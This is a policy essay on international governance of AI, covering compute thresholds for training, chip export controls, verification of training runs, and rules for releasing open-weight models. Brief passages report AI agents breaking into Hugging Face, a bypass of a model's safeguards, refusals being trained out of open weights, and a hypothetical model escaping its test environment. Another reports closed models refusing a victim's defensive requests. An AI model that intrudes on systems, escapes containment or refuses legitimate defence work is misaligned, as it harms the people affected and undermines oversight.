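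A larger market does not guarantee success. *Unilateral Jurisdiction to Provide Global Public Goods* (Ganesh, 2017) describes a European Union rule that made airlines pay for emissions from whole flights to and from Europe, including outside European airspace. The EU's highest court upheld the rule, but after 23 countries threatened retaliation, the EU limited it to flights within Europe. Under a law aimed at foreign AI companies, a small country may be unable to get evidence about a training run in California, and a large market like the EU may back down if the United States retaliates over EU investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

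### Aviation safety ratings

American aviation ratings have changed foreign regulation more directly. Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration has checked whether other governments' aviation regulators meet international safety standards. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add new ones. American airlines may not sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

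India lost its top US aviation safety rating in January 2014 and regained it in April 2015, after its government approved 75 new inspector posts. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023, after changing its aviation law. Thailand took more than nine years to regain its rating. The downgrade works mainly on countries whose airlines want more access to the American market, and a restored rating shows better supervision rather than fewer crashes.

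This kind of pressure intrudes little on sovereignty. The standards come from a UN agency that almost every state belongs to, and the United States controls only access to its own airports. A country knows what it has to fix and can regain its rating by fixing it. AI has no comparable set of agreed standards. Aviation inspectors can check licences and maintenance records against decades of experience, while AI evaluators still disagree about which tests reveal a dangerous model.

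### Certifying whole countries for AI

Robert Trager and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), want to use similar pressure for AI. Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote the study of nuclear attacks, is one of the authors. Their scheme has three main parts:

1. A new international organisation sets minimum standards for civilian AI and checks how each government regulates its companies.
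2. It certifies jurisdictions, meaning countries or other areas with their own laws, and leaves governments to supervise individual companies.
3. Members refuse imports that contain or rely on AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They can also refuse to sell those jurisdictions AI chips and other specialised inputs.

Because the organisation certifies governments, it need not inspect every company or learn all their secrets. A government that wants access to foreign markets has a reason to regulate, and each government can choose how to meet the standards. The proposal excludes military AI, which states would be reluctant to open to foreign inspectors. A government could exploit this exclusion by classifying its most dangerous project as military.

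The import ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can identify a refrigerator but can't tell from inspecting a car whether an uncertified AI model helped to design it. People can download open weights, which don't pass through customs. The ban would also do little against a company that uses a dangerous model internally and exports nothing.

Trade law is another obstacle, though perhaps not a decisive one. Ganesh notes that in 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body rejected an American ban on shrimp caught with nets that endangered turtles. The United States then applied the ban more flexibly and tried to negotiate with the affected countries, and the appeal body accepted the ban in 2001. A certification scheme that used the same tests for every country would have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge than one that targeted China.

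Whether the scheme works also depends on which countries stay out. Losing American chips and European customers would be a severe penalty for a small country that failed certification. But if the United States refused to take part, the other members would have to give up American AI or exempt it, and an exemption would leave out the country with the most powerful developers.

### What chip controls have achieved

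Chip export controls are already a form of outside pressure on AI. In October 2022, the United States stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules in 2023 after Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market. The Netherlands has also kept ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China.

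The controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers. In 2024, the founder of DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. China still has much less AI computing power than the United States, though differences in investment explain some of that gap.

Smuggling has weakened the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The controls have also given China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Chinese developers have learned to use their limited computing power efficiently, and their best open-weight models are only months behind American ones.

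The controls therefore seem to have slowed China, but there is little sign that they have made its AI policy safer, which they were not designed to do. China cannot get the chips by adopting better safety rules, whereas India could get its aviation rating back by improving its regulator. The United States has also relaxed the controls for other reasons. In 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell some restricted chips to China in return for a share of the revenue.

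Control over chip supplies has had a clearer effect on a smaller country, the UAE. Its leading AI company, G42, agreed to remove Chinese equipment to keep access to American technology, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. The condition concerned security and competition with China, but it shows that a buyer with few alternatives will change its conduct to get chips. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) warns that this dependence lets supplier governments decide for political reasons who gets chips first.

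A US rule of January 2025 came closer to linking chip exports to safety. It would have let approved data-centre operators import more chips if they met security standards, including protection against the theft of model weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

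## Where a threshold for training compute could sit

American aviation ratings put effective pressure on other governments partly because each government knew what it had to fix. Most proposals for AI aim for similar clarity by setting a limit on training compute. The proposed limits range from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP, a 100,000-fold difference. Some require a company to report any training run above the limit, and others forbid the run.

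### Why compute, and how much

Regulators would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, as Scher and colleagues concede in explaining their draft treaty. A developer can estimate training compute in advance because it has to plan how many chips to use and for how long.

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by their average speed and the length of the run. An H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, can perform 989 trillion operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the estimates here assume an average of 40 per cent of that speed. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days, and 100,000 would reach 10^26 in the same time. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep outside monitored buildings under the draft treaty, would need about five years to reach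 10^24.

Large runs also need buildings that outsiders can see. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can find most sites this large if nobody is trying to hide them. They cite a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 H100s is less conspicuous because it uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel.

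A foreign government can use a data center's size to work out the most computing the site could do in a month, but not whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Nuclear testing was easier to check. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and each could estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves.

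### What the existing figures trigger

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The legal text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, also lets the Commission designate models trained with less compute if they have equivalent capabilities or impact. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

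American rules have mostly set the threshold at 10^26 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above that figure. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (Rahman, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026). California's SB 53 also uses 10^26, and it counts compute from later fine-tuning and other material changes to the model towards the total (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figure.

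| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule or proposal | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Advance report, and approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| 10^23 | The same draft, for further training of existing models | Prohibition |
| 10^23 | Revoked US order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report to the US government |
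| 10^24 | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Prohibition |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to test the model, reduce risks and report incidents |
| 10^26 | Revoked US order | Report to the US government |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks from the largest developers, and incident reports |

Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they expected models trained below it with current methods to be safe, and wanted a margin in case methods improved. They estimate that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above this limit by mid-2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the limit.

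Other campaigners for strict controls chose very different thresholds. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, one proposal bans training above 10^25 operations, while two others require a licence from 10^25 and ban training only above 10^27. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 limit in about seven hours and the 10^27 limit in almost ten months. The two proposals with the higher limit also cap how fast a data centre may compute, at 10^19 or 10^20 operations a second. A data centre running at the lower cap would take more than three years to reach 10^27, which would give other governments time to notice and respond.

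### Why a reporting figure cannot license outside action

California's threshold determines which companies must publish documents and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for violations. If it covers a harmless model, the company does some unnecessary paperwork. A legislature can sensibly set such a threshold low enough to cover many harmless models, because missing a dangerous one would be worse.

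If other states used the same figure to decide when to sabotage a data centre, each harmless model above it could lead to a needless attack, possibly on a nuclear power. Under the expected-harm test, an attack needs much stronger evidence than a reporting duty does, and training compute provides little of it. Epoch AI, cited by Rahman, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and training GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10^25. Both models are above the European figure, and hundreds of millions of people have used them without a catastrophe. GPT-5 is below the Californian figure, although it was OpenAI's flagship model when it came out in August 2025.

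Domestic figures also reflect domestic politics. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed the European Commission to raise its threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Easing that burden is a legitimate consideration in a law for the European market, but it would be a strange reason for deciding which countries may face outside action.

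Consent also matters. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits so low that the signatories had to scrap dozens of large warships. Those governments had negotiated and accepted the limits, whereas no country has agreed that it gives up protection against interference by hosting a training run above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

A compute threshold can also miss models that pose serious risks. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks too, for instance because they reach many people or are connected to other software. In *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), the state's legislature similarly finds that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

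### How a fixed number goes out of date

Researchers keep finding better training methods and data, so a given level of ability takes less compute each year. If efficiency triples yearly, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take a ninth as much compute two years later, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The later model would fall below California's threshold and only just exceed Europe's.

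Tripling is close to an older estimate of 2.83 times a year, cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Newer estimates differ widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also has a median of about 10, but its individual estimates run from 2 to 400, and it calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the rate at about 60. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6, but it holds data and model size fixed, which leaves out much of what the others count.

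The table applies four of these rates to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The last column assumes a 29-day run at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed two years later | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (Gundlach) | 3.9 × 10^25 | 39,000 |
| 3 times (older trend) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 10^24 | 1,000 |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 2.8 × 10^22 | 28 |

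At Epoch AI's rate, within two years a project that needs a 100-megawatt site today would fit in a building that satellites can't pick out. That may overstate the problem, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that some of the most important improvements save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. Developers with few chips may therefore gain less than the rates suggest. MIRI's rate also concerns catching up with a level that another model has already reached, so it is a better guide to how quickly others could copy a dangerous model than to when the first one will appear.

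*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the price of using a finished model to reach a given level of performance may fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Cheaper chips or stronger competition can lower this price even if training takes as much compute as before. Lower prices don't make a training threshold out of date, but they make it easier to get more out of a model by running it for longer.

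A model can often solve harder problems without further training if it works on them for longer or tries many answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime it compares counts training compute and that none imposes a duty based on the compute used to run the model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The draft treaty therefore has a separate limit of 10^23 for further training of existing models, which is 1 per cent of the European figure.

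Developers can also save compute through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of its larger model's performance for about 3 per cent of the training compute. If the same saving applied to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, which is uncertain, the smaller model would need only 3 × 10^24. The larger model must be trained first, so a threshold could still apply to its developer. Developers could also divide a training run among many small sites, and Rahman's simulations suggest that this could get around even strict limits, though at a higher cost.

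Some people conclude that thresholds should fall over time, while France and Germany want Europe's to rise. The two groups want thresholds for different purposes. A threshold meant to pick out the few most advanced models has to rise as developers use more compute. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were about to pass 10^25. A threshold meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach has to fall as training becomes more efficient. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its figure when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", which is closer to the first purpose, but outsiders who fear a catastrophe mostly care about the second.

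### Checking a training run

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: making sure monitored chips are not doing forbidden work, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips.

For monitored chips, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared run to check the result. If they still had doubts, they could require the operator to switch the chips off. Under the draft treaty, a developer planning a run above 10^22 would first have to give inspectors all its training code and data. The treaty's technical body could also ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Companies would be reluctant to show so much to inspectors from a rival country. Scher and colleagues think chips that can securely report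 their own use are two to five years away.

New AI chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. For example, only three companies make the high-speed memory these chips need.

Existing chips are the hardest to account for. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A tenth of that million could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month if the chips were as fast as H100s and somebody gathered them in one place. A site that large would be difficult to conceal, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule one out completely.

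Monitoring also doesn't cover sites that governments close to inspectors. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects states to resist inspection of AI chips in military data centres, even where they have nothing to hide. Barnett, who works at MIRI, argues that governments should build the monitoring system now, while the chips are still concentrated in large sites, so that they can restrict training later if they decide to.

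### A binding core with a capability test

One way to make a compute figure less crude is to combine it with evidence of what the model can do. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, published by the Geneva-based ICT4Peace Foundation, proposes three layers of rules:

1. A binding international agreement covers only loss of control over the most advanced AI and its misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. It applies to models trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP that also show abilities well beyond the previous state of the art.
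2. States cooperate voluntarily on technical matters, such as shared tests and a common format for reporting incidents.
3. Each state decides everything else for itself, including how people may use AI and what content it may produce.

The model for the threshold is bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and kept most other banking rules national. Regulators identify those banks partly by size and partly by judging how hard they would be to replace. Stauffacher would have the UN's scientific panel on AI review the threshold at fixed intervals. Poorer countries would get help with computing and open models in return for accepting the limits.

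Stauffacher argues that no country loses much by agreeing to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country. That is true of the outcomes, but governments will argue about activities that might lead to them. The high threshold better addresses worries about sovereignty. At the price Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion, so the binding rules would not affect most countries' AI projects.

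The capability test has two problems. Tests can show an ability only once a model has it, so the combined threshold can't be used to stop a training run before it starts. And if a model counts only when it goes well beyond the previous state of the art, the second model able to design a pathogen might not count, because the first had already set the standard. A fixed list of dangerous abilities would avoid the second problem. The proposal also leaves the duties of states above the threshold to negotiation, so it defines which models the agreement would cover but not what outsiders could do about them.

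### A graded scheme

A more complete scheme would use compute to decide which projects deserve attention, and require other evidence before anyone acts against them. The figures below are illustrative:

1. **Notification.** If a company plans to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the host state tells other governments and publishes a summary of the risks. A large weather model would be exempt. A smaller run would count if the developer's own assessment predicted a dangerous ability.
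2. **Inspection.** Above 10^26, a technical panel can send inspectors if it has a specific reason, such as an earlier model that broke out of its test environment or gave real help with making a pathogen. The host must have accepted inspections by treaty or as a condition of buying chips. States that send inspectors open their own sites on the same terms.
3. **Refusal of trade.** Other states stop selling chips to the host if it blocks an inspection it had accepted, or if it lets a run continue after inspectors have found a serious danger. They resume sales once the host complies.
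4. **Stronger measures.** No amount of compute is enough. Countermeasures still require a previous legal wrong, and force still requires self-defence or the Security Council's authorisation. The states concerned would also need evidence about this particular project, the agreement of several governments that had judged it independently, and a good reason to think that milder steps would fail.

A country that refused an inspection could lose its chip supply, but the refusal alone would never justify force. The scheme therefore doesn't rely on Vitoria's argument that keeping outsiders out is an act of war. States can usually refuse trade without such a scheme, so the third step is mainly a promise not to cut off chips over AI safety until the stated conditions are met.

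The figures would lapse every year unless the panel renewed or changed them. Without this yearly review, the list of projects that require notice would soon be too long to be useful or leave out the dangerous ones.

A company with 100,000 H100s would need about 88 days for a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the host state blocks inspectors in the second week, refusing to sell the company more chips won't stop the run, because the company already has all it needs. Trade pressure has to come earlier, when the company is ordering chips and building the site. Sellers could make inspection a condition of purchase, much as the United States made removing Chinese equipment a condition for G42 in the United Arab Emirates. This would not work on the United States, which designs most of the chips.

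### Who would accept it

Supporters of national control could accept notification, since the host state would still decide whether a training run goes ahead. They could hardly object to other countries choosing what to sell. They would reject inspections without a state's consent, and might say that a country dependent on foreign chips has little real choice but to consent. The American government would probably refuse even the technical panel. Poorer countries would have more reason to join if the scheme gave them access to AI, as Stauffacher proposes.

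Supporters of conditional sovereignty would recognise Taylor's sliding scale in the four steps. They would agree that compute alone makes nobody liable to interference, because using many chips wrongs no one. But if a government knew that a project seriously endangered people abroad and protected it anyway, they would hold that it had lost some of its right to object, whether or not it had signed a treaty. If a government could not supervise the project itself, they would want outsiders to offer technical help before interfering.

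Lawyers who rely on the duty of care would find the first step familiar, because the International Law Commission's 2001 articles already provide for an assessment and notice. They would also welcome the absence of a new right to use force.

MIRI's researchers would object that the scheme acts too late. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, other states may be unable to verify that its owner has deleted every copy. Training it may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so controlling it afterwards would mean monitoring far more places. He therefore favours stopping runs at a cautious compute limit, before anyone has evidence of danger. Testing checkpoints during the run would help, but a dangerous ability might appear between tests or only after further training. The objection is strong if a single model could cause an irreversible disaster. But it is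 a better argument for a limit agreed among states that share the fear than for attacking a state that doesn't, because a limit set before there is evidence will also stop many harmless projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja would probably like the published sequence of steps but not the wait for several governments to agree. Their main trigger is AI research that runs without people, and a company could reach that point without an unusually large training run. Mazarr could support notification and inspection as ways for the United States and China to watch each other, but he wants them to promise never to attack each other's AI projects.

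## Where a threshold for model release could sit

A developer can obey every limit on training compute and then publish the finished model's weights. People in every country can download them within hours, and nobody can recall the copies, so outside action can work only before the weights are published.

### What publication changes

Governments may have very little time to act before a model's weights are published. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) noted on 23 October that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had made the model available on its own servers that day and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. During those 12 days, foreign governments could test the model over the internet and ask China to stop the release.

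People who download a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so most people would have to rent the computers. Governments could ask the companies that rent them out to watch for attackers, but this control weakens as smaller models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year.

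Harm from a release also depends on what other people choose to do with the model. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model, and a gang in Romania removes its refusals and uses it to shut down a hospital in Canada. Romania has the clearest duty to act, because the gang works from its territory. China only let a company publish a model that thousands of other people used harmlessly. To blame China, Canada would have to show that Chinese officials could have foreseen this kind of attack, and that the gang couldn't have carried it out with another model. Tests from before the release might prove the first point, while the second depends on the model's marginal risk.

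### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. The expected harm without the release is rarely zero, because attackers can hire experts, trick closed models into helping, or use existing open models.

In an invented example, a new model is good at breaking into hospital networks. Attacks on hospitals kill an average of 5 people a month with the tools attackers have now, and would kill 20 a month if anyone could download a model this good. If another developer will publish an equally good model in six months, releasing this one now adds 15 × 6 = 90 deaths, since deaths after that would happen anyway. If an equally good model is already available to download, the marginal risk of releasing this one is close to zero.

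Delaying a release is worth much more when defenders use the time to prepare. If hospitals need eight months to fix their software, a release now leaves them exposed for eight months, and a release in six months leaves them exposed for two. If they need only five months, the six-month delay prevents all the extra deaths.

This way of counting has a serious weakness when developers use it to justify their own releases. Each can say that a rival will publish something similar in a few months, and each may be right, because the rivals reason the same way. Ten releases that each add little can together make a dangerous ability available to everyone. A fairer rule would subtract the harm that people can already do with downloadable models, but not the harm they could do with models that rivals are expected to publish later.

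### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a broad index of AI ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It still led the open models on 3 December with the same score, so its lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

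Kimi matched the closed model Claude Fable 5.1. If Anthropic had published that model's weights on the day it came out, people could have downloaded a model that good 64 days sooner. A closed developer that published its best model today might bring open access forward by about three months, which would mean about 45 extra deaths in the hospital example.

The exposure added by Moonshot's own release depends on how soon another open model reaches Kimi's level. If another developer gets there with the same 175-day delay that Ergo had at its release, it will do so in late February 2027, and Moonshot's release will have added nearly four months of exposure. The added exposure will be shorter if another Chinese company reaches that level sooner.

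The gap between open and closed models on a broad index can differ from the gap in the abilities that people fear most. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open model on its cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Publishing a leading closed model would therefore add about twice the exposure to cyberattacks estimated from the three-month figure, or roughly 100 deaths in the example.

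The same gap gives governments advance warning. When a closed model first shows a new hacking ability, they have perhaps half a year before anyone can download a similar model. That is long enough to fix the most important hospital and power systems, but probably too short to negotiate a treaty.

None of these figures is exact. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the gap in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so public tests may make open models look closer than they are. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private,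 which would also make the true gap longer.

### Four possible triggers

Training compute is the easiest threshold to check, but it is less useful for decisions about release than for decisions about training. By the time of release, evaluators can test the model directly. Compute also doesn't show whether people can already download something just as dangerous. A compute threshold is best for determining which developers have to run the tests.

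Measured ability in biology or cyberattack is closer to what outsiders worry about. Evaluators can ask a model to break into a practice network, or compare how far untrained people get in planning laboratory work with and without its help. Cyber tests are more convincing because an attack either works or doesn't. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a pathogen, so evaluators rely on written questions and harmless substitutes, which may miss the practical skill a real attempt needs.

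Another possible trigger is that a model's safeguards fail once somebody modifies it. Nearly all open-weight models would meet this trigger, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, so it can't separate a dangerous release from a harmless one. Some models barely have any refusals to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and risky biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it. Because safeguards can be removed, evaluators should test a model's ability with them off. Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data is a better safeguard than refusals, because an attacker then has to teach the model something it never learned.

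The remaining trigger is the absence of an independent review before release. Other governments can establish this without proving that the model is dangerous, and they can complain before anyone gets hurt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a strict form of review on 30 November 2026. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes a system in which government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test new frontier models, and regulators could block a release if the risk was unacceptable. The value of a review depends on the reviewer, and a government that wants its companies to win may approve everything.

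### How the EU, the United States and China treat open weights

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers who publish a model under a free and open licence from some of its paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially valuable for models that a developer plans to release openly, because enforcement is harder after release. The Commission can order a developer to recall a model, but a recall does not remove the copies on other people's computers.

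No US federal law requires developers to get approval before publishing a model's weights. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open models and leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary process for companies and the government to work together on releases. California's SB 53 covers open releases by the largest developers. It requires them to publish a report on the model by the time they release it, but the state can't use this requirement to block the release.

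American officials have been less relaxed about other countries' open models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that in late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot published Kimi K3, the White House hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. The White House accused Chinese developers of improperly copying American models through distillation. This complaint is mainly commercial, and a ban would do little for safety, since criminals would ignore it. By December the ban was still only a possibility, according to Xataka's *Amazon no ha conseguido el mejor modelo de IA del mundo*.

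China regulates AI services for its own public more closely than the models its companies publish. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. The measures exclude research and development that a company doesn't offer to that public, so uploading weights for foreigners to download appears to fall outside them. A Chinese standards committee warned in 2025 that open models can help criminals build malicious versions, but its framework is only guidance. Policy otherwise favours openness. @IT describes open weights as part of China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and reports that the backers of Moonshot, Z.ai and others include a state fund of about $8 billion.

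### Withholding a model

A developer can give different users different versions of a model instead of publishing its weights. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic still sells its models this way. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the company's software sends many questions about biology and hacking to less capable models, and that security teams and life scientists can apply for fuller access.

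Three days after the June release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. An official cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners using Mythos. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

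Anthropic argued that the bypass added little risk beyond what other models already posed. In its tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable had found. All the models it tested, including Kimi K2.7, which anyone could download, could also reproduce the one working attack. If that is right, shutting Fable off because of this bypass prevented almost nothing. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the comparison can't show what a broader bypass would have allowed.

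The order also stretched American law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department treated letting a foreigner use a model over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. American export rules generally exclude information that a company has made public, so a developer that keeps its weights private can face tighter controls than one that publishes them.

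Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been evaluating the models, reportedly lost access too (Consensus Drift, *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*). The United States was probably within its rights, as it is when it refuses to sell chips. But withholding a model can leave people abroad less safe. A hospital in Kenya that can't use Mythos to find flaws in its software may face attackers with a similar open model six months later. A government that restricts such a model has good reason to share the flaws it finds in software that other countries use, even if no law clearly requires it to.

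### The case against restricting open weights

The Commerce order is probably the best recent argument for open models. Companies around the world had built work on Fable and lost it in one evening because of a decision in Washington. Anyone running downloaded weights on their own computers would have been unaffected. Countries that can't train a leading model already feared this kind of dependence, and a ban on open weights would remove their main protection against it.

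Many people already depend on open models for ordinary work. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* reports that in early December, 73 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many models, was handled by models from Chinese developers, whose leading models are mostly open. OpenRouter isn't typical, since American companies had 81 per cent of AI app downloads in the third quarter. Price explains some of the difference. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer says that cheaper models can do many routine tasks for up to 50 times less.

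Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to get help from leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It used Z.ai's open GLM model instead, according to @IT. After the White House hinted at restrictions that month, 235 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter against regulating open models. Some signatories sell closed models and would gain from a ban on open ones, which makes their opposition more persuasive.

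Other critics think restrictions achieve too little to justify them. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models are now so close to the best closed ones that it hardly matters who gets Mythos. Others point out that instructions are only a small part of making a biological weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. A release might therefore add much less biological risk than test scores suggest.

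These arguments are very strong against a general ban but weaker against a threshold that covers a few models for a short time. A university in Addis Ababa that has to wait a month for the newest weights can keep using last month's model. Uren is right that the gap is small, but six months is enough time to repair a great deal of software. Hugging Face defended itself with a model well behind the frontier. A stronger objection is that a notice rule could gradually become a veto for the leading states, whose companies would profit from it. That is a reason to exclude any power to block releases from the rule and to give poorer countries a part in reviewing the tests.

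### What each trigger could support

| Trigger | Duty to notify other states | Trade response |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute alone | Yes, for the largest models | No |
| Dangerous ability, tested with safeguards off | Yes, with a summary of the results | Yes, if no downloadable model has the ability and the host lets the release go ahead |
| Safeguards that fail after modification | No | No |
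| No independent review before release | Yes | Only until a review takes place |

Requiring notice places little burden on developers, so weak evidence of harm can justify it. If developers had to give 30 days' notice before publishing weights, Moonshot would have released Kimi K3.1 Pro 18 days later than it did. Foreign governments could have used the time to test the model and warn their hospitals. A duty to give notice would need a new agreement, because the 2001 rules on notifying other states cover only physical harm and may not apply to software.

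A short, fixed list of abilities, such as guiding an untrained person through making a pathogen, should trigger notice even when an open model already has them. A trade response should have a higher threshold because it hurts people who had no part in the release. It should depend on marginal risk, and it suits biological threats better than cyberattacks because software companies can repair a flaw within days of learning about it, while a vaccine takes months to make and longer to distribute.

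Trade pressure has to come before a model's release, just as it has to come before a training run, so a seller could supply chips only to developers who agree to have their models reviewed before release. This might work on a developer in the Gulf, but probably not on Chinese developers, who already manage with fewer American chips.

None of the triggers justifies force. An attack after publication would not remove any copies of the model. An attack beforehand might stop one release, but if another developer is only six months behind, it would delay a comparable model by only six months and risk a war.
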